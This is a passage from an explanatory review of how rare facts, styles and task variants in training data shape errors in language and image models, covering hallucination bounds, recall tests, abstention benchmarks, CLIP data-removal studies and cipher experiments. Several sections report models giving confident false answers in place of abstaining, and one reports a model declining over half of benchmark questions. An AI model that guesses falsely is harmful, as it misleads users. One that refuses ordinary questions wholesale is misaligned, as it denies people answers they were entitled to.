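In this version, s is the share of the N training examples whose question occurs once with an answer, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which are the only statement of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, 2/E is about 0.005 and the next term is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, if people come up in the questions as often as in the training data. A matching result shows that some calibrated model gets at most about 20.1% wrong.

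The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The classifier is tested on a set of statements, half of them true and half random false ones. If 20% of the statements are about people whose birthdays were not in the training data, the classifier can only guess on those and gets about half of them wrong, or 10% of the whole test. The paper proves that the language model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate, which here means at least about 20%.

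These errors mostly concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. Birthdays that appeared once are used only to estimate how much is missing, and a good model can memorise them, as in Feldman's argument. The test questions come from the training distribution, so the bound shows that a model can be forced into errors even when the kind of question stays the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists distribution shift as a separate cause of errors and gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

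Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors on facts that occur several times, such as the titles of published articles. The bound therefore can't explain why BLOOM-176B failed on about three quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents. Those failures must have other causes, such as limited capacity or too little training, though some of the ten documents probably didn't contain the answer.

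The size of the bound depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that if some unseen facts can be more probable than others, the error term grows with the amount of training data, and the bound becomes uninformative once there are enough documents. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

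Abstaining changes the result most. In the birthday example, a model could say "I don't know" about every person whose birthday it had not seen, make no errors and still answer about 80% of the questions correctly. This would make it a poor predictor of text, with a δ of at least 0.18, but post-training can trade calibration for fewer false answers. Rarity therefore guarantees that a model will lack some answers, but the model can abstain instead of giving false ones.

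### Stored facts that a question fails to bring out

Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model that gives a wrong answer has the right one in its parameters, which neither the document counts nor the bounds show. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted the facts and wrote ten test items for each, and another step used web search to remove questions with more than one possible answer. Each model answered each item eight times with thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer) and eight times without. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

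| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The article up to Paterson's name, to continue or with a question at the end | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | A question that names the band | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | A question that names Paterson | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | A direct or reverse question with four options | The correct option |

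A model passes an item if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two encoding items without thinking. They count it as known if the model passes all four open questions, made up of a direct and a reverse question, each worded in two ways. Showing a model the original text before the answer is as close as an outside tester can get to the conditions of pretraining, so the method also works on models whose training data is secret.

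| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

For nearly all the remaining facts, a model failed the encoding items but could answer with thinking. Larger Gemma3 models encoded many more facts, but also had more facts that they encoded and could not recall. In the strongest models, only a small part of the failures come from facts the model did not encode.

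Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. So it directly recalled about 84% of all the popular facts and 60% of all the rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by only about three points. The gap in recall was larger than the gap in encoding for 10 of the 13 models, all except the three smallest Gemma3 models.

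**Reversed questions.** Berglund and colleagues earlier documented the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Calderon and colleagues found a milder version in all but one of the models they tested. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

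The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

That conclusion may be too strong. A multiple-choice question supplies the missing name, so a model could check whether Paterson was the bassist of each band listed. This requires only the link from band to bassist, which is the direction in the original article. The result does still show that the fact is stored and usable.

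Models answered questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording no better than conversational ones. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests of the difference, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. That correction is strict, so the tests could have missed a difference of a few points. The rewording was also mild. Nishida and colleagues found that replacing a familiar name with an unfamiliar one for the same person can change whether a model answers correctly.

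Models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most about 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach stored facts, although a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. These models also gave the right answer more consistently, which is evidence against the explanation that thinking merely varies the answers and so makes one of the eight answers more likely to be right. The Gemma3 models with 4 billion or more parameters, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to give at least one correct answer but gave correct answers less consistently.

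Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Rare facts gained more partly because the model had failed to recall more of them without thinking. Thinking recovered about 55% of those failures for rare facts and 73% for popular ones, so rare facts remained harder to recover. For GPT-5, by contrast, thinking recovered a little over 70% of the failures on both reverse and direct questions. It gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

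### Whether rarity and distance interact

These results look like an interaction, in which distance does more harm to rare facts than to popular ones. The encoding items are near the training data because they repeat the source text, while the open questions are farther away because they leave it out. For Gemini-3-Pro without thinking, the percentages of all facts are:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
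|---|---|---|---|
| Source text given (encoded) | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Question alone (encoded and recalled) | 84% | 60% | 24 points |

Removing the source text lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points for popular facts and about 35 for rare ones. But rare facts fail 11 times as often as popular ones with the source text, and only about 2.5 times as often without it. The figure of 11 is very uncertain because each group contains about 430 facts, so the 0.5% failure rate for popular facts with the source text represents only about two failures. Still, distance from the training distribution increases the effect of rarity in percentage points but reduces it in relative terms.

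The scoring rule may also exaggerate the contrast. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two items, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 97% chance of passing any item about a popular fact and a 90% chance for a rare one, with or without the source text, and that its results on different items were independent. It would be scored as encoding 99.9% of popular facts and 99% of rare ones, but as knowing only 89% and 66%. The gap would grow from 1 point to 23 even though distance had no effect. Real answers about the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is probably smaller. A fairer test would compare results on the direct question with and without the source text, separately for popular and rare facts. The version with the source text is already one of the encoding items.

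Even a fair comparison of this kind would not fully separate rarity from distance. Rare facts tend to appear in fewer wordings, so the same form of question is often farther from the training data when it asks about a rare fact, and that distance could explain the lower recall. The experiment does show that when strong models get a rare fact wrong, they have usually stored it, at least for facts of this kind.

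Even a Wikipedia fact on a page that few people read may appear many times in training data, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia and other websites copy it. Facts from the least-viewed fifth of these pages are therefore still some way from being the rarest. Page views also measure readers' interest rather than occurrences in training data, and a page with few readers can contain facts that appear in many databases. Calderon and colleagues call page views an imperfect proxy and expect a direct count of occurrences to show even stronger trends. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sources. A deputy mayor's birthplace on a council website, for example, could well be missing from the model altogether.

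### Guessing when a fact is missing

Calderon and colleagues excluded responses in which a model declined to answer, and few models declined often. The failures in their experiment were therefore mostly false answers. But a model that lacks a fact, or can't recall it, could say so instead.

Ordinary scoring discourages abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses about 0.99 points on average. The paper proposes telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score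 only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. It also reports accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false.

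A model's guess rate can change a lot while its accuracy barely changes. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from the winter of 2025–26. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the successor's guess rate was 38 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guess rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

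The latest results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are from a revised test that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, the model gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. The lowest guess rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Third, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards. A model that knows more therefore doesn't necessarily guess less often when it doesn't know the answer.

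A model can also have a low guess rate because it is too cautious. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. But GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.9% of the questions, and the paper describes this as a serious limit on the model's usefulness.

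Guessing also depends on the form of the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests small open models on concepts that do not exist, and which therefore have effectively no exposures. The models wrongly said yes 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept exists, and invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The second question assumes that the concept has a meaning, and in ordinary text a definition usually follows such a question. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, and the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

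## Image models: counting concepts against removing look-alikes

Researchers can train a modest image model from scratch in a few days, so they can change its training data and measure the effect. Most of these experiments use CLIP, which has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training moves the numbers for each image toward those for its own caption and away from those for other captions. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. This is called "zero-shot" classification because CLIP gets no further training for the test.

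CLIP did well on sketches, cartoons and paintings that earlier models, trained on photographs, mostly got wrong. But its training data comes from the web, which has plenty of sketches and plenty of pictures of concepts such as goldfish. Its high scores could therefore come from familiar concepts, familiar-looking pictures, or real generalisation.

### Counting concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the concepts in models' tests appeared in their training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also scenes and actions, from 27 test collections. They examined 34 models, including 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. The training data came from five collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned images.

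A training example counted towards a concept only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. For captions, software reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked it up in an index. For images, a tagging model called RAM++ checked for each concept, using short descriptions that GPT-4 had written. Udandarao and colleagues set a strict threshold for the tags, which made the tags more reliable but missed some images that showed the concept. Checking both was worthwhile because the image and caption had no concept in common in 5 to 36% of examples, depending on the collection.

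Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(count)

Here b is the gain from ten times as many examples. The table gives the average accuracy of one CLIP architecture, ViT-B-16, after training on three of the collections.

| Training examples of the concept | CC-3M (3 million images) | CC-12M (12 million) | LAION-400M (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
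| None found | 4% | 16% | 52% |
| 1–10 | 12% | 26% | 52% |
| 10–100 | 17% | 32% | 57% |
| 100–1,000 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39% | 57% | 71% |

With CC-12M, b is about 10 percentage points. If CLIP recognises a concept 32% of the time after 50 examples, it would reach about 42% with 500 and 52% with 5,000. The first ten-point gain takes 450 more examples, the next takes 4,500, and a third would take 45,000. This is what Udandarao and colleagues mean when they say that linear improvements need exponentially more data.

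The table also shows that the number of examples of a concept only partly explains CLIP's accuracy on it. With 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept, the same architecture reaches 27% after training on CC-3M and 61% after training on LAION-400M. The concepts in the two groups differ, but those in the LAION group are probably more obscure, since a concept with 500 examples in a small collection usually has many more in a large one. So the other images in LAION seem to help CLIP recognise rare concepts. They may also explain the 52% accuracy on concepts with no counted examples in LAION, although the strict counting method probably missed some. Udandarao and colleagues left such concepts out of their main analysis for that reason.

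The trend held when Udandarao and colleagues changed the wording of the captions, when they counted only images or only captions, and when they tested a model whose training images and captions were all synthetic. For image generators, the trend was weaker, and published human ratings didn't follow it consistently. They therefore asked six volunteers to judge portraits of 360 public figures generated by Stable Diffusion. The portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions, and accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the count.

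They also built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, with a median of about 98 examples in LAION-400M. The ViT-B-16 model trained on LAION-400M scored 67% on ImageNet and 39% on the new test. The best of the 40 models scored 83% and 72%. Rarity can't explain all of the gap between the two tests, because many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft types that are hard to tell apart however many examples a model has seen.

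### Holding similarity down while the counts vary

Common concepts also tend to have training images that look more like the test images, so distance could explain the trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates or near-duplicates. They removed the 50 million images most similar to test images, trained CLIP on the other 150 million, and recounted the concepts in them. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of the count.

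This control is the most direct attempt to limit similarity while letting frequency vary, and it shows that the trend doesn't depend on the closest look-alikes. One important limit is described in Udandarao and colleagues' appendix: they ranked the images by similarity to ImageNet's validation photographs alone, but they tested models on 17 classification and two retrieval collections. Images that closely resembled the other test pictures could therefore have stayed in the training data.

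The other limit is that removing look-alikes caps how similar training images can be to test images, but doesn't make that similarity equal for all concepts. Suppose the cap is 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical. Thousands of goldfish photographs may remain, some just below 0.7, while the closest remaining photograph of a rare newt is at 0.5. The goldfish test image is then still both of a more common concept and closer to the training data. A stricter control would compare test images whose nearest training images are equally similar but whose concepts differ in how often they appear in training.

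### Removing look-alikes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of removing look-alikes in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numbers a CLIP model produces for them. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data.

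To test whether similarity caused the difference, they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M and retrained CLIP each time. Removing the most similar images did much more harm than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images did no harm. So having fewer images probably doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy in Udandarao and colleagues' control.

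Mayilvahanan and colleagues then made a more precise comparison with ImageNet, on which researchers had trained earlier models. For each test image t, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every LAION image x that was more similar to t than that photograph was:

delete x if s(t, x) > the highest s(t, x′) for any ImageNet photograph x′

Here s is the similarity between two images. The researchers also added the ImageNet photographs to the LAION data, so that each test image was exactly as far from its nearest neighbour in the new training set as in ImageNet.

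For the sketches, this meant deleting 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of objects, they deleted 5.7 million images, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. On the other four test sets, which mostly contain ordinary photographs, accuracy changed by less than 1% of its previous value.

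A model trained only on ImageNet that recognises ordinary photographs as well as CLIP does would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP got 44.8% even though its nearest training images were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet's, so the distance to the nearest example can't explain the gap of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of the training data helped CLIP learn more general features, but they did not test these explanations separately.

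### Removing whole styles

In a later experiment, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed entire styles instead of look-alikes and got a very different result. They called sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures renditions, and distinguished them from natural images mainly by their flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used most of them to train classifiers, and set the threshold so that about 98% of the images classified as natural were natural. They trained CLIP on the resulting 57 million natural images and, for comparison, on other sets of the same size that included renditions.

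| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Leaving renditions out of the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely affected accuracy on natural images. Some test sets contained pictures of the wrong kind, and with those removed the drop was even larger, from 39.6% to 17.8%. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there was no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing styles.

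This result is compatible with the one from 2023, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present it as a direct challenge. Suppose the test image is a sketch of a dog. The 2023 method deletes sketches that closely resemble it, but can leave sketches of cats, cartoons of dogs and photographs of dogs. CLIP can still learn how a sketch represents an animal from the sketches of cats, and what a dog looks like from the photographs. If all renditions are removed, CLIP has no examples from which to learn how drawings relate to real things.

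The numbers support this explanation. By a strict count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M. The deletions for all six test sets together removed about 12 million images, but the share of renditions was still at least 6.4%, or around 11 million images. The 2023 experiment had removed near neighbours but left the domain, meaning the whole group of images in a style, largely in place.

The later experiment can also be described in terms of rarity, since it reduced the number of renditions almost to zero. It left plenty of examples of dogs, but every drawing of a dog was then far from all of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions to the natural images in stages. Models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helps CLIP recognize drawings, but each added rendition helps much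 more than each added photograph.

### Sketches of objects seen only in other styles

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested how much CLIP can learn about sketches of an object from other pictures. They used DomainNet, which shows the same classes of object as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw images (very simple doodles). They kept the training sets similar in size and mix of classes, and always tested CLIP on the same sketches, whose classes it had seen as photographs. The first five training sets in the table contain no sketches of the tested classes, while the rest contain some.

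| What the training data contain besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes that are possible answers in the test | 19.2% |
| All the other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All the other styles, and sketches of other classes that are possible answers | 28.1% |
| All the other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
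| All the other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of the tested classes raised accuracy by 24.8 points over training on photographs alone. CLIP gained 17.4 of those points, or about 70%, without seeing any sketch of the tested classes. The objects were familiar in every case, so the improvement came from training images closer in style to the test sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed look-alikes in 2023, because sketches of other things remained in the training data.

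Sketches did not always help. When the training data had sketches of some of the possible answers but not of the tested classes, accuracy was slightly lower than without any sketches. Kempf and colleagues think CLIP learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat or a horse, a model may learn to treat any sketch as evidence for "cat" or "horse" and give one of those answers for a sketch of a dog. Using sketches of classes outside the test raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%, which fits this explanation. But these sketches came from another collection, so differences in the drawings could also have contributed.

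CLIP failed more clearly on doodles. After training on doodles of some classes and on all the other styles, it recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the remaining classes. Removing mentions of the style from the captions did not help. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer components with the other styles, so what CLIP had learned about an object from photographs probably did little to help it recognise a doodle of that object. A style can therefore be present in the training data and still be too different from the others for CLIP to combine it with what it has learned about objects.

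### New combinations of concepts

Some experiments combine a style with an object, as in a sketch of a dog, and others combine objects with each other. Wiedemer and colleagues found that new combinations of objects hardly reduced CLIP's performance in image search. When CLIP had to find the caption for an image, it did slightly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, but still performed well. The researchers used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies because a search for two objects succeeds only if CLIP recognises both. If CLIP recognises one object 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, independently, it finds both 45% of the time.

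Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect when they compared usual and unusual pairs. Rare pairs often contain rare words, so they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often this would happen by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

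Suppose "broom" and "spaniel" each occur in one caption in a thousand. By chance, they would occur together in one caption in a million. If they occur together in only one in ten million, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is negative, meaning the pair is rarer than the words' separate frequencies would predict. Qu and Xie kept only words with more than 10,000 occurrences in LAION-400M, so no individual word was very rare.

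One study generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with a second concept, and asked CLIP to identify the object. It ranked the pairs by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how often two concepts appear together in the training data relative to what their individual frequencies would predict. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Across four sizes of CLIP, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest. The low-PMI pictures therefore show concepts that are common in the training data, but in combinations that are far from it.

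An image generator may also draw unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of a second object into real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. After they trained CLIP further on such edited photographs, the gap on new ones fell to 1 point, but the link between PMI and accuracy on the fully generated pictures hardly changed. CLIP had learned to handle pasted objects without becoming much better at unusual pairs in general.

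Qu and Xie's results may differ from those of Wiedemer and colleagues because Qu and Xie tested more unusual combinations. The photographs in the earlier experiment showed ordinary scenes with only mildly new combinations, whereas Qu and Xie included pairs that never occur together in the captions. The tasks also differed. In Qu and Xie's task, the second object could interfere with CLIP's naming of the first, but in a search every recognised object helps to find the right picture.

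Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, looked at combinations of verbs and nouns in videos of people cooking. They used EgoVLPv2, a model that matches videos with descriptions, and counted how often each verb, each noun and each pair occurred in its training data. Their regression estimates the effect of each count while holding the other two fixed:

score = α + β₁ log(1 + pair count) + β₂ log(1 + verb count) + β₃ log(1 + noun count) + error

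Pairs with higher counts had better retrieval scores even after this adjustment. Retrieval was also better for familiar pairs than for new pairs made of a familiar verb and a familiar noun.

A model can score better without recognising the verb-noun pair, because the standard scoring gives separate credit for the verb and the noun. For a video of someone cutting an onion, "wash onion" earns part of the credit. Guo and Wray therefore tested whether the model ranked "cut onion" above both "cut tomato" and "wash onion". For pairs with higher counts, the model favoured the right noun more strongly but the right verb slightly less. They also improved retrieval by adjusting the scores according to the pair counts, without changing the trained model. Some of the benefit of frequency may therefore come from favouring common answers rather than recognising them better.

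More data may not solve the problem if it repeats the same combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations seen in training. A greater variety of concepts and combinations improved performance on new combinations, but more data alone did not. With enough variety, the models learned to represent a picture as a sum of separate parts, such as one for shape and one for colour. The researchers proved that a model with this structure can handle every new combination after seeing only a few combinations. CLIP and DINO (an image model trained without captions) did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they have this structure only in part.

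### Whether the trends hold in newer models

The frequency trend still appears in CLIP-type models from 2026. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sorts ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 25 groups by their frequency in LAION-400M's captions and again finds a log-linear relationship between frequency and accuracy. The paper's training method, DynamiCS, shows the model rare concepts more often. It did better on rare concepts than a standard method that processed twice as many training samples, and performed almost as well on common ones.

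That result is evidence that rarity has an effect of its own. Showing a model the same rare images more often increases its exposure to them without bringing any training image closer to the test images. If the two methods drew on the same collection, as the comparison implies, distance in the raw data can't explain the improvement.

Larger models and better data also reduce the effect of rarity. Udandarao and colleagues found that, among the larger models, accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.6 points for every point gained on ImageNet, so the gap narrowed as models improved. The effect of unusual pairs has been more persistent. Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, which passes CLIP's description of an image to a language model that answers questions about it. On both main question sets, accuracy was about 15 points lower for questions with the least usual combinations of words. A version with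 OpenAI's own CLIP had gaps of 10 and 13 points, even though the researchers had to use counts from LAION-400M because that CLIP's training data is secret.

The evidence for general-purpose models that accept images is much less direct, because outsiders usually can't count the concepts in their training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) instead uses the frequency of emotion words in written text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised emotions with common names better than those with rare names, although the test had equal numbers of each, and the pattern was consistent across languages. But common emotions such as happiness may also be easier to see in a face, and both models are more than a year old. The log-linear trend is well established for CLIP and its relatives, but its size in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

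## Ciphers, arithmetic and puzzles: common tasks and their rare variants

A model can only recall a fact it has stored, but it can work out a sum or decode a message by following a procedure. A procedure for addition works equally well for common and uncommon numbers, so a model that does much better on the common ones either hasn't fully learned the procedure or doesn't apply it consistently. Several research groups have therefore kept the procedure the same, or nearly so, and varied how often the task, its input or its answer occurs in text.

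### Common and uncommon numbers

An early experiment of this kind used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appeared in that data and asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was always below 100 and the second was at most 50. They then calculated

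gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of first numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 78 percentage points between common and rarer numbers. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, so they were rare only compared with the others.

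These numbers differed in difficulty as well as frequency. Round numbers are common and also easy to multiply, since 20 × 18 is 2 × 18 with a zero added. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounds may remain. The gap disappeared on a very easy task. Given 16 solved examples, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, with 100% accuracy. It converted years to months with 57% accuracy and a gap of 59 points. GPT-J is long out of date, and the experiment now matters mainly because it led to better-controlled ones.

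### One cipher with 25 settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 1 to 26 and a shift of k, the rule for decoding is

plain letter = coded letter − k, plus 26 if the result is below 1

With a shift of 13, the word "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "uvca". Decoding them by hand takes the same steps:

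| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with a shift of 13 | F = 6 | G = 7 | N = 14 | L = 12 |
| Subtract 13 | −7 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Add 26 if below 1 | 19 = S | 20 = T | 1 = A | 25 = Y |
| Coded with a shift of 2 | U = 21 | V = 22 | C = 3 | A = 1 |
| Subtract 2 | 19 | 20 | 1 | −1 |
| Add 26 if below 1 | 19 = S | 20 = T | 1 = A | 25 = Y |

People use some shifts far more than others. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) confirmed that these were the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web pages. They then gave GPT-4 the same 100 news sentences in all 25 shifts. Each prompt named the shift and included an example.

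GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With each of the other 22 shifts, it decoded fewer than 3%. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, although it did well with shifts of 1 and 3.

Difficulty can't explain this pattern. If larger shifts are harder because they require more counting, a shift of 2 should be easier than a shift of 3 and much easier than a shift of 13. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose shift ciphers for *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* because a shift's complexity is clearly separate from its frequency in text.

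Whether the rare shifts are also farther from the training data depends on the measure. By the size of the shift, 2 is next to both 1 and 3. By the strings of letters it contains, though, text in a rare cipher is unlike almost everything in the training data. A shift of 13 turns "the" into "gur", which appears often in forum posts, while a shift of 2 turns it into "vjg", which is much rarer. The experiment rules out difficulty as an explanation, but it varies rarity and this kind of distance together.

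GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, and note that shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. Such texts probably show the coded and plain versions together more often than forum posts do, which would make each occurrence more useful for learning.

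### Other tasks with a rare twin

The same work includes several other pairs of tasks, and GPT-4 did better on the common task in every one:

| Common task | Rare variant | Accuracy on common task | Accuracy on rare variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an acronym from the first letters of words | Use the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Use an invented version with the ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
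| Calculate (9/5)x + 32 | Calculate (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For x = 328 it gives 590.4 + 32 = 622.4, which GPT-4 got right. The second gives 459.2 + 31 = 490.2, but GPT-4 answered 457.6. The same inputs give different answers under the two formulas, so GPT-4 might have done worse on the second because its answers were less common numbers. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran another version in which both formulas had the same answers and the inputs differed. GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature formula and again 0% on the other.

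Reverse sorting might be harder in itself, and sorting numbers is a way to check. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order. This suggests that its difficulty with reverse alphabetical order didn't come from working backwards.

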